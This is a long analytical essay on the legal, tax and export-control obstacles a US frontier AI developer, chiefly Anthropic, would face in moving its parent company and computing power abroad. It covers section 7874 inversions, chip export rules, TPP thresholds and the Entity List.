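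Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a narrower victory in 2000. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also recognised that code performs tasks as well as expressing ideas, and that national security can justify some restrictions. The judges sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

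Both cases are about text that people write and read. Nobody writes model weights by hand, and people can't learn much by reading them, so a court could easily treat them as more like a machine than an essay. A departing company would also be sending the weights privately to its own servers, so it would struggle to explain what it was communicating and to whom.

The constitutional argument is much stronger if the developer wants to publish the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, free-speech values underlie both the exclusion of published software from the EAR and IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. A judge might well hesitate to let the government ban a publication in advance. But a company that published its weights to get them out of the country would also be giving them to its competitors.

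### Keeping a departure secret

Woodruff is clearly right about the chips. Smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time, while a frontier developer would have to move millions. Those chips sit in large data centres that officials can easily watch, and the cloud companies that own many of the chips know where they are. Hundreds of employees would also have to make plans with their families, and some would talk to journalists. If the company were listed in New York, it would have to tell its shareholders about the plan before asking them to approve a foreign parent.

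Weights are different because the company can copy them. A two-terabyte file takes less than half an hour to send at 10 gigabits a second. Woodruff argues that officials would notice a highly capable model appearing abroad without the long training run needed to make it. That would help them find the culprits but not recover the weights. If the company sends the copy before BIS imposes a control, the transfer is normally legal and doesn't need to be secret.

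A company therefore could not move everything abroad at once without the government finding out in time. But this is little evidence that the government would find out in time about one copied file.

### Whether officials would want to act

Woodruff's main evidence that the government would try to stop a departure is the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The Biden administration also said that the country must not move critical chip technology offshore. Congress has passed limits on foreign chip sales with votes from both parties, and the federal government has bought a tenth of Intel. Woodruff compares the departure of a leading AI developer to Lockheed Martin, the largest American weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada.

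These policies show that officials want AI development to stay in the United States, but none was a response to a company trying to leave. The Action Plan also called for selling American AI systems to allies, so an official could cite it to defend a large expansion in Britain.

One reader objected to Woodruff's view, arguing that the Trump administration might not try very hard to stop a company from moving to London, since it allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China over objections from both parties. Woodruff accepts this as weak evidence of a more permissive government but thinks the cases differ. Nvidia's sales bring profits and jobs to the United States and make foreign customers dependent on American technology. The government can also stop future sales if it changes its mind, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

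The point about changing course is persuasive, but the one about profits is less so because a developer's shareholders could remain mostly American after a move. The Treasury would lose tax revenue and officials would lose control. Those losses matter, but they are smaller than losing the whole business.

The June order, which Woodruff's essay doesn't discuss, is better evidence than any of these policies. The administration cut off every ally along with its adversaries, even though it had promised not to create a licensing system. According to Bracy, officials called export controls a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. If the administration was willing to impose export controls over a software flaw, it would probably impose them to stop the model from leaving for good.

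The policy can also change quickly. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes how, in June, President Trump delayed an order on voluntary reporting, signed a weaker one, and then restricted the two models. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to treat similar models the same way, and quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever". The government's response to a departure could depend heavily on which company was leaving and its relationship with the president.

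### The cost of acting against an ally

Woodruff expects the US government to block moves even to allied countries, because a friendly government might use frontier AI against American interests. Washington could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying the company some American services, such as cloud computing. Woodruff cites earlier cases in which Washington pressed foreign banks to reveal Americans' accounts, threatened allies over chip exports to China, and used sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

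In those cases the United States wanted allies to help against someone else. In a dispute over a developer in London, it would be asking Britain to give up the jobs, tax revenue and influence it would gain if the company stayed. The closest historical warning for Washington is the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982, when the Reagan administration dropped its controls on European subsidiaries within months. Blocking a company from leaving is still easier than controlling one already abroad, because before it leaves, its chips, weights and executives are within reach of American courts.

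Blocking a departure would also do commercial harm. Axios warned that the June restrictions gave foreign customers a reason not to build their future on American AI. Stopping a company from moving to an ally would give those customers another reason to look elsewhere, and would give founders a reason to start their next company outside the United States. The administration would probably accept this harm to keep one of the two or three leading developers, but it might not for a smaller one.

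A threat to leave would more likely end in a negotiated settlement than in prosecutions. Anthropic promised the government early access to its models in return for lifting the June restrictions, and Nippon Steel accepted a presidential veto over moving U.S. Steel's headquarters. In both cases the government got most of what it wanted without testing its powers in court.

### Leaving suddenly or gradually

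A sudden exit is an obvious target for the government because it comes with an announcement, a date and a list of assets to keep in the country. Officials could send a letter on the evening of the announcement and have an IEEPA order ready within days. Woodruff's conclusion is hard to dispute in this case. Even if some of the orders were unlawful, the company would run out of time before it could prove it.

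A gradual exit consists of steps that multinational companies take every year:

| Step | US approval needed in December 2026 | Quickest way to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hire researchers in London | None | No direct power |
| Copy the weights to London | Usually none | Letter from BIS |
| Put new chips in Norway | Usually none | Letter or new rule from BIS |
| Add a London parent with the same, mostly American, shareholders | Usually no security approval | IEEPA order |
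| Sell control to a foreign fund | CFIUS can review the sale | Temporary CFIUS restrictions, then a presidential order |

The company wouldn't have to move its existing chips. If all its computing power were in the United States and it doubled the total every year by building only abroad, half would be abroad after one year and three quarters after two. One of Woodruff's readers made a similar point, that over two years or more the location of new hardware matters much more than the location of old hardware. In practice, a developer that has already committed to renting American data centres for years would move more slowly.

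Woodruff replies that even a gradual departure would provoke a substantial backlash, and that the company would still struggle to stop relying on American banks and cloud providers. The Biden administration saw this risk, since its AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power some large American companies could place abroad. But BIS has rescinded that rule. Officials would have to decide which new office or data centre had turned ordinary expansion into a departure, and they could easily wait too long.

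The government's leverage would shrink but not disappear as more of the company moved abroad. Until the company had moved its best model weights and enough computing power to run them, a single letter from the government could still stop its most important work. Moving gradually is safest for a company that stays on good terms with Washington for several years, but such a company also has the least reason to leave.

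## Tax and company law when a US parent moves abroad

A developer can usually put a London parent above its Delaware company without security approval from the US government, unless the president forbids it. Its directors and shareholders must agree, and possibly its lenders and cloud suppliers too. Even then, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may tax the London parent as an American company.

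### The share exchange

Start-up lawyers call this kind of transaction a flip. *Unlocking global potential*, a guide for German founders by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes the usual direction, in which shareholders swap their shares in a German company for shares in a new Delaware company. This makes it easier to raise American money. The same swap can put a foreign parent above a Delaware company. The firm warns that a flip becomes more complex and incurs more tax the longer a company waits.

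A company with thousands of shareholders can't collect a signature from each of them, so it uses a merger. The developer sets up a London company, which sets up a Delaware subsidiary. The subsidiary merges into the developer and disappears, and every share in the developer becomes a share in the London company. The developer keeps its contracts, and the London company becomes its only shareholder. Delaware law ordinarily requires approval from the directors and then from the holders of a majority of the votes. Shareholders who vote against the merger have their shares converted too.

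At Anthropic, the board and shareholder approvals depend on different groups. Anthropic's prospectus gives the founders' company one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. It gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect most of the directors. If a merger counts as a general matter, the founders could carry the shareholder vote by themselves, but a board mostly chosen by the trust would have to approve the plan first. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside investors would have little say either way.

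Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so their influence would come from their contracts. Loan agreements often let the lender demand repayment if a new owner takes control, and cloud contracts may require the supplier's consent to such a change. A swap that leaves the same people owning the group might not trigger these clauses, depending on the wording. Anthropic has so much computing power on order that it would want its suppliers' written agreement before attempting a swap. Investors in a private company can usually veto mergers too, although they normally give up that right when the company lists.

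Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has not needed a two-thirds vote to merge into an ordinary company. Keeping the public purpose after the merger is harder. A British company can write one into its articles, and its directors must then pursue it, but shareholders with 75% of the votes can normally change the articles. The trust would also need a special share in the London parent. Otherwise it would choose directors for a subsidiary while another board ran the group.

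Smaller companies have moved their parent company abroad. The German law firm YPOG moved the software company Codesphere from an American parent to a Societas Europaea (SE), a type of company under European Union law. The firm carried the American governance arrangements over to the SE's single board and turned the employees' share plan into a stock option programme.

If the company is listed, its new parent must also register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the commission's usual test, the parent must file the same reports as a US company if Americans hold most of its votes and its business is run mainly from San Francisco.

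### The anti-inversion rule

Whether a company is American for US tax purposes depends on where it was formed. A US company could therefore once shelter its foreign profits from US tax by placing itself under a Bermuda parent company and changing nothing else. Tax lawyers call this an inversion. Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*.

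The section applies when a foreign company acquires substantially all the property of a US company, directly or by buying its shares. If the US company's former shareholders own at least 80% of the foreign company, by vote or by value, because of their old shares, the IRS treats the foreign company as a domestic one for all federal income tax purposes. No tax treaty can override this. If a US company's shareholders exchanged all their shares for shares in a new London parent, they would own 100% of it, so the parent would owe US corporate tax at 21% on the same basis as before. Britain would also tax it, at a main rate of 25%, and the company would have to rely on tax credits to avoid paying twice on the same profits.

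If the US company's former shareholders own between 60% and 80% of the new parent, the parent counts as foreign but its American subsidiary faces penalties for ten years. The main one is that losses can't reduce the subsidiary's taxable income below its "inversion gain", which is its income from transferring or licensing property to the foreign side of the group. If the subsidiary licenses model weights to the group's London company for $20 billion in a year when it also has $20 billion of deductible losses, the two would normally cancel out. Under section 7874, it owes 21% of $20 billion, or $4.2 billion, and can't use research credits to reduce the bill. Its directors and senior executives may also owe a 20% excise tax on their share options.

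The rule has an exception for a group with "substantial business activities" in the parent's new country, compared with its business worldwide. This can exempt a merger if the combined companies do enough business there (August, *Corporate Expatriation Transactions and the Anti-Inversion Rules*, 2014). The IRS issued temporary regulations on the exception in 2012 (The Tax Adviser, *IRS Issues Regulations on “Expatriated Entities” Under Sec. 7874*, 2012). The current regulation, which *Inversion Regs Define Business Activity and Inversion Gain* dates to June 2015, requires at least 25% of the group's employees, payroll, tangible assets and income to be in that country.

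A developer that had expanded in London for several years might meet the staff and payroll tests, and with enough British data centres it might also meet the asset test. The income test is much harder to meet because it depends on where the customers are. A company that sells its models worldwide is unlikely to earn a quarter of its income from Britain, and sales in France and Germany wouldn't count towards a British parent's total.

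Founders who resign and start again abroad are outside section 7874 as long as their new company doesn't acquire the old one's business.

### How large a foreign partner would have to be

Without the exception, a developer can get below the thresholds only by merging with a foreign company large enough to dilute the developer's shareholders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) put Anthropic's value in May at $965 billion including $65 billion of new investment, or about $900 billion before it.

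If a developer worth $900 billion merges with a foreign company worth $P billion, and everyone receives shares in proportion to value, the developer's old shareholders own 900 ÷ (900 + P) of the combined company. At P = 225 they own exactly 80%, which still triggers the rule, so the foreign company must be worth more than $225 billion to avoid it. To bring the old shareholders below 60%, it must be worth more than $600 billion.

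Both figures rise as the developer grows. Anthropic's IPO in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). At that value, the partner would have to be worth more than $375 billion for the deal to get below 80%, and more than $1 trillion to get below 60%. Inquisitr noted that Anthropic was by then worth more than Samsung. Very few foreign companies are large enough, and hardly any of those would fit naturally with an AI developer.

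The rules for counting ownership raise the effective thresholds further. Section 7874 disregards shares that the foreign company sells in a public offering related to the deal. If a new London parent took over the $900 billion developer and sold $300 billion of shares to the public, the old shareholders would own 75% of the parent but be treated as owning 100%. Treasury regulations also exclude most other shares issued for cash, and some of the shares of a partner whose assets are mainly cash and investments. A Gulf investment fund therefore couldn't solve the problem by paying cash for a large stake.

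The regulations also restrict how the two companies can adjust their sizes before a merger. A developer can't shrink itself by paying an unusually large dividend shortly beforehand, and its foreign partner can't count the part of its value that came from buying US companies in the previous three years. The Treasury announced the second rule in April 2016, while the American drugmaker Pfizer was planning a $160 billion merger with Irish-based Allergan. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned about 56% of the new company. Because Allergan had grown by buying American companies, the rule could have pushed the Pfizer shareholders' counted share above 60%. The companies cancelled the merger within two days of the announcement.

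The new parent's country also matters. If a developer and a French company merged under a new parent in London, and the developer's shareholders received between 60% and 80% of its shares, the regulations would generally ignore the French shareholders' stake. The London parent would then be taxed as a US company, whereas a French parent might have been treated as foreign.

Anthropic has a further problem, because the 80% test applies to votes as well as value. Suppose it were worth $900 billion and merged with a $400 billion partner. Its old shareholders would own 69% by value. But if the founders kept a share with 50.1% of the votes and all the other shares voted equally, the old shareholders would have about 85% of the votes, and the parent would be taxed as American. If the founders kept that share, the partner would have to be worth slightly more than $600 billion to bring the old shareholders'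 votes below 80%, and about $3.6 trillion to bring them below 60%, so realistically the founders would have to choose between their control and a foreign tax status.

### Tax on shareholders and on intellectual property

Shareholders normally pay no tax when they swap shares in a merger, because they have received no money. Section 367 of the tax code makes many swaps for shares in a foreign company taxable. American shareholders can defer the tax only if, among other conditions, they together receive no more than half of the foreign company and that company was worth at least as much as theirs before the deal. A $900 billion developer would therefore have to merge with a foreign company worth at least $900 billion for its American shareholders to defer the tax.

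If an early employee holds 10,000 shares that cost $1 each and are now worth $83, the price in Anthropic's offering, the swap would produce a taxable gain of $820,000. At the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains, the employee would owe about $195,000 and might have to sell shares to pay it.

A parent that section 7874 treats as American is also a domestic company under section 367, so exchanging shares for its shares normally doesn't trigger that tax. Moving to a plain London parent therefore costs shareholders little in tax, because the company remains American for tax purposes. The table assumes a $900 billion developer, equal voting rights and no business-activity exception.

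| Value of foreign partner | Old shareholders' stake | Tax status of new parent | American shareholders' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a new London shell) | 100% | American | Usually untaxed for now |
| $225 billion | 80% | American | Usually untaxed for now |
| $400 billion | 69% | Foreign, with penalties for ten years | Taxed at once |
| $700 billion | 56% | Foreign | Taxed at once |
| $1 trillion | 47% | Foreign | Usually untaxed for now |

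None of this moves the company's property, which stays in the Delaware subsidiary. If the subsidiary sells its intellectual property to a foreign company in the same group, it owes tax on the market price. If it exchanges the property for shares instead, section 367 taxes it as if it had sold the property for yearly payments based on what the property earns. If the IRS attributed $6 billion of a London company's annual profit to technology from San Francisco, the Delaware subsidiary would owe about $1.26 billion in tax a year, even if the London company paid it nothing.

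These payments can continue long after the original model is obsolete, because under the tax regulations, using the transferred technology to develop new technology still counts as using it. A model trained in Norway with American code may fall outside the Export Administration Regulations and still produce taxable income in the United States.

The Delaware company can also export its weights without transferring property to anyone for tax purposes, for example by copying them to its own server in Norway and keeping all the rights to them.

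The tax on transferring chips is smaller. Companies can now deduct the whole cost of most new equipment in the first year, which reduces the equipment's value for tax purposes to zero. If a developer deducted $10 billion of chips this way and contributed them to a foreign subsidiary when they were worth $7 billion, it would have a $7 billion gain and owe about $1.5 billion in tax.

### Foreign under one law and American under another

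Export law and tax law can classify the same parent company differently:

| Parent company | US person under export rules? | Headquarters for chip rules | US tax status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company whose managers move to London | Yes | British | American |
| New London parent above a Delaware company, run from San Francisco | Only its US office | American | American |
| The same parent, run from London | No | British | American |
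| Company founded in London, run from San Francisco | Only its US office | American | Foreign |
| London parent after a merger with a larger British company, run from San Francisco | Only its US office | American | Usually foreign |

The second and fourth companies could have identical staff, shareholders and products today, but the IRS would treat them differently because one of them used to be American. The company founded in London would still owe US tax on the profits of its San Francisco office, but not on all its worldwide income.

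A developer concerned only with export control may find it acceptable to remain taxed as a US company. It can move its managers to London, change its headquarters under the chip rules, and avoid the exit taxes, but it will have to pay for the reorganisation and its tax bill will stay much the same.

### Langdock's return to Germany

One AI company, Langdock, moved its parent out of the United States in 2026. The Berlin start-up, founded in 2023, sells businesses a platform for using AI models. In March 2025 its chief executive, Lennard Schmidt, called the United States "more dynamic" in AI and said a move there was still possible, according to Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025). In June 2026 it emerged that an American company, Langdock Inc., already owned the whole German business.

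By September the founders had reversed this, as the Swiss lawyer Steiger (2026) describes in *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* A ready-made German SE, renamed Langdock Holding SE, took over all the shares in the operating company, Langdock GmbH, from Langdock Inc. The American company became a limited liability company. German trust companies belonging to the three founders' investment firms now hold at least some of the SE's shares. Langdock says that founders and employees based in Europe own 80% of the company, but it still names two American investors, General Catalyst and Y Combinator, as its main backers. Steiger considers it unclear who really controls the company.

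Langdock moved for commercial reasons. It advertises the new structure with the slogan "From Europe, for the World" and wants to become a European hyperscaler, a cloud provider on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft. *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026) adds that the company plans to invest in its own data centre. European customers increasingly want suppliers that the US government can't control, and Langdock could less easily promise that with an American parent.

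Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) calls Langdock's move highly unusual and says the company spent millions on it. Tax may account for much of the cost, because Langdock Inc. was giving up shares in a business that had grown quickly. Langdock probably also had an advantage over a San Francisco developer under section 7874, because its operating company was already in Germany and it could plausibly meet the business-activity exception there.

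The move did little to free Langdock from export controls. Its operating company was German before and after the move, so it was always a foreign person under US export rules. Steiger points out that Langdock still relies mainly on American computing infrastructure and AI models. If the Commerce Department again cut off foreign users of an American model, Langdock's customers would lose access too.

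Moving abroad would cost a frontier developer far more than a few million dollars, because tax on gains rises with the value of the business. Langdock's *Building the all-in-one platform for internal GenAI adoption* lists an early funding round of $3 million, and for a company that small, lawyers' fees make up a large part of the cost. If Anthropic transferred its business out of the Delaware company to a buyer that the IRS accepted as foreign, and $1.2 trillion of its $1.5 trillion value were untaxed gain, the tax at 21% would be $252 billion. That is more than all the company's cash, including the $81.3 billion that its November offering raised.

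### Anthropic's decision to list as a Delaware company

Anthropic's best opportunity to move its parent company abroad was between June and October 2026, when it was preparing to list and had no public shareholders to persuade. It had confidentially filed draft listing papers by 1 June, eleven days before the export order. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that the order might worry investors, while bankers expected the offering to raise between $30 billion and $60 billion. The prospectus of 26 October still offered shares in the same Delaware company.

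*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the filing's warning to investors that the government could take "disproportionate regulatory action" because of the company's views on safety. Zhou summarises the filing's warnings about China. New US rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China, require it to add technical access controls, or limit where it offers its models, and Beijing could restrict American models in return. Moving the parent company to London would not by itself protect Anthropic from most of these measures.

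CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering was the largest ever and that the share price rose on the first day of trading. The June order had ended months earlier, so this is weak evidence of how investors would react to a lasting one. But it suggests that a developer can raise very large sums as an American company even after the US government has shown that it can switch off the developer's best products.

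## Getting chips and computing power from a foreign base

A developer that moved its parent company to London would need new chips every year to keep up with its competitors. No factory makes frontier AI chips in large numbers without American technology, so the US government could restrict the company's supply wherever it went. As of December 2026, a British company normally needs no US licence to receive such chips in Britain, but needs one to receive them in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi. The developer would also have to decide how much computing power to keep renting from American cloud companies, which own most of the world's largest data centres.

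### Why chips made in Taiwan come under US law

The H100 was for several years the standard chip for training large models. Nvidia designed it in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it in Taiwan. TSMC uses machines from several countries, including American machines that deposit and etch the chip's layers and check them for faults. A finished H100 can go from Taiwan to a buyer in London without entering the United States.

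An advanced chip made outside the United States can still be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under section 734.9(h), the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. This Bureau of Industry and Security rule covers advanced chips, and computers that contain them, if they are the direct product of certain technology or software subject to the EAR, such as an American design, or if they come from a factory that relies on American equipment.

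The factory test is very hard to avoid. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A chip that a British company designed with only British software could still come under the EAR if TSMC needed one American machine to test it. Samsung and Intel, the other main makers of the most advanced chips, also depend on American equipment.

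Until January 2025, the BIS rule (in its November 2024 text) covered only chips going to certain countries, including China and the Gulf states, and chips going anywhere to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. It did not cover an H100 shipped from Taiwan to a British company in London. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced these limits with "any location worldwide", and BIS kept the new wording when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls this a major development.

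The London buyer still needs no licence. But BIS can now require one for London without first extending its jurisdiction, and its sanctions against individual companies cover chips that have never been in the United States.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS gave almost no warning of its new chip rule, filing the text on 16 November and putting it into force three days later, with public comments to follow until January. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. If the White House is now setting chip policy this directly, a developer on bad terms with the president has more reason to worry about its chip supply.

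The rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips they can't buy. Because BIS did not treat remote access as an export, a Chinese developer could lawfully train a model on Nvidia chips in somebody else's Malaysian data centre. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS decides applications case by case.

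The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for European customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims about the legality of older rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so the legal position of those data centres is unsettled.

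This control isn't aimed at customers like a London developer, so the developer's own use doesn't count towards the 12 million, but use by other tenants in its data centre might. If one of them is a large Chinese customer, the operator could need a licence for every new chip it installs there, including those for the London developer. Moving the Chinese tenant to a different building wouldn't necessarily help, because BIS counts sites together if they are networked to share work and data as a single system.

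The developer's customers could cause a similar problem. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a company that sells Chinese businesses extensive use of its models is arguably selling them computing power indirectly. BIS might not read the phrase that broadly, but a developer that left the United States partly to sell more freely in China would need to find out whether it does.

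The rule's other main control requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would divert the chips, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Exporters using the exemption for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent must file reports. These are monthly, with the first cycle beginning on 1 December, according to an investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

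### How many chips make 12 million TPP

BIS introduced TPP in October 2023 to compare chips of different designs. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers in the calculation. BIS multiplies by two because each multiply-and-add step contains two operations.

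Chipmakers usually count both operations in their advertised speeds, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Some advertised speeds are twice as high because they assume the chip can skip zeros, but BIS ignores this shortcut.

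To get the aggregate TPP of a shipment, exporters add up the TPP of every chip in it, according to licence instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile. If the data centre control adds up chips in the same way, these are the numbers that would exceed its threshold:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
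| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

A Chinese company could therefore rent 757 H100s from a foreign data centre without triggering the control, but not 758.

That is very little computing power by frontier standards. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, the 758 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights. A one-gigawatt data centre could run about half a million B200s, assuming each needs two kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Their combined TPP would be 18 billion, or 1,500 times the threshold. The operator could therefore need a licence for its next delivery because it rented less than a tenth of one percent of its capacity to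 Chinese companies.

### The same order with an American and a British parent

Suppose a developer with its head office in San Francisco orders 10,000 B200s for a data centre that its Malaysian subsidiary owns in Johor. Because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is American, the seller can ship the chips without a licence as long as it files its reports.

If the developer moves its head office to London before placing the order, the seller needs a licence, even though the subsidiary, the building and the chips are the same. Until BIS grants the licence, the developer is paying for a data centre that has no chips.

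If the developer puts the chips in Britain instead, it makes no difference whether its head office is in San Francisco or London:

| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Data centre in Malaysia | Data centre in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence, if the exporter reports | No licence |
| Britain | Licence | No licence |
| China | Licence | Licence |

The table assumes that neither data centre sells large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If the British one did, the seller would need a licence whoever its parent company was.

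The result in Malaysia also depends on which company receives the chips, because the exemption covers a company that is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent. If the developer had a London parent but its Delaware company was still run from San Francisco, the Delaware company could apparently receive the chips in its own name and keep the exemption. This is uncertain because BIS has not defined "headquartered", and a cautious seller might apply for a licence anyway.

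The developer could probably keep using any chips that were already in Johor when it moved its head office, because there is no in-country transfer if the same subsidiary is running the same servers. BIS took a similar approach in its May 2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It told genuine data centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). But the London developer would need a licence for additional chips, and probably for replacements.

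The London developer could also rent chips from an American cloud company. If Amazon buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, it qualifies for the exemption because the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The developer can then rent the chips, because the limit on renting applies only to customers from Macau and embargoed countries. If the developer reserved the whole building, BIS might object that it was the real end user. Otherwise, renting from an American cloud company is the easiest way for a developer that has left the United States to expand in Malaysia, although it would then rely on an American company, which it presumably wanted to avoid.

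Britain's favourable position could also change. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the commerce secretary add any country to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system, among other consequences. If Lutnick added Britain and extended the existing exemption to it, American companies could keep building data centres there, but a developer that had moved its headquarters to London would need a licence. A worldwide licence requirement could achieve the same thing but would be much less targeted.

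Lutnick would have to say that Britain presented an unusual risk of diversion, which would be hard to justify and would offend the British government. But he wouldn't need a new statute, an emergency declaration or a letter to the company.

### What the rule does not restrict

A company headquartered in London can rent as much computing power as it can afford, in Britain, Norway or Texas. The November rule sets no limit on the amount and doesn't treat formerly American companies differently. The country-by-country limits on chips were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which is no longer in force.

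Data centres in the United States also appear to fall outside the new limit on Chinese customers, because deliveries within the country are not exports. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat.

The rule also does not treat renting a computer as an export. Its controls still depend on the delivery or transfer of the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has materially narrowed, but not entirely abandoned, its old position on cloud services. BIS therefore has no general power under this rule to order a cloud company to disconnect a British customer.

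The rule doesn't control the use of finished models either, so a London developer that trained a model on American chips in Norway could sell access to it in France.

### Where the computing power is and who owns it

Most frontier training takes place in the United States, on computers that a handful of American companies own. According to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's hyperscale data centre infrastructure. By one common definition, a hyperscale data centre uses at least 100 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 80,000 American households.

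Public figures on AI chips are incomplete because companies don't have to disclose where they keep them. In May 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI clusters in its database, and China had 15%. These shares are approximate because the database covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

Developers' announced contracts show the same concentration. In October 2025 Amazon began operating a group of American data centres, mainly for Anthropic, with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. That month Google also agreed to give Anthropic access to up to one million of its AI chips, and in November Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. OpenAI's largest early site, in Abilene, Texas, runs on Oracle's cloud, and in October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying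 $250 billion of services from Microsoft.

Google and Meta, by contrast, own most of the data centres they train in. They could move their head offices without renegotiating with a landlord, but their buildings, power connections and chips would still be in the United States.

Besides losing its rented capacity, a departing developer may have software that doesn't suit the chips available elsewhere. Amazon has mainly offered its Trainium chips through its own cloud, so a developer that has spent years tuning its software for them would have to rewrite much of it for Nvidia chips before it could train at full speed elsewhere. A developer that already uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would have less to rewrite.

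Renting from an American company's data centre in London would solve the problem of distance but leave the AI company exposed to American control. The cloud company is a US person with most of its business in the United States, and it needs BIS's cooperation to keep importing chips into its data centres around the world. If officials asked it to drop one customer, it would have a lot to lose by refusing, even if the law didn't clearly require it to comply. During an emergency, the president could also forbid the service under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

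European cloud companies such as Nscale, in London, and Nebius, in Amsterdam, are less exposed to this pressure. But they use Nvidia chips in their data centres, so BIS could restrict their supply. They are also much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. A departing developer could help one of them grow by signing a long contract, but by industry estimates a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, most of it for chips and other equipment. The developer would have to find the money while still paying for capacity in the United States.

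If the developer kept its American contracts until they expired and placed each new order with a European operator, a refusal by Amazon or Microsoft would eventually be only an inconvenience. The developer would still depend on the US government allowing the European operator to buy chips.

### What an Entity List designation would do

Moving abroad would expose a developer to a new risk, being put on the Entity List. The Export Control Reform Act authorises a list of "foreign persons" who threaten US national security or foreign policy, as BIS notes in its extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension, so BIS can list a company incorporated in London but not one incorporated in Delaware.

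A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which companies go on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. It can list a company that has broken no law if specific facts give it reason to believe the company is involved in, or may become involved in, activities contrary to American security or foreign policy.

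BIS would probably refuse most applications to supply a listed London developer. The chip rule now applies worldwide, so the listing would cover practically every advanced AI chip, including one that TSMC made in Taiwan and a Japanese distributor shipped to Britain. Under the rule's 2024 wording, an ordinary listing might not have covered that shipment.

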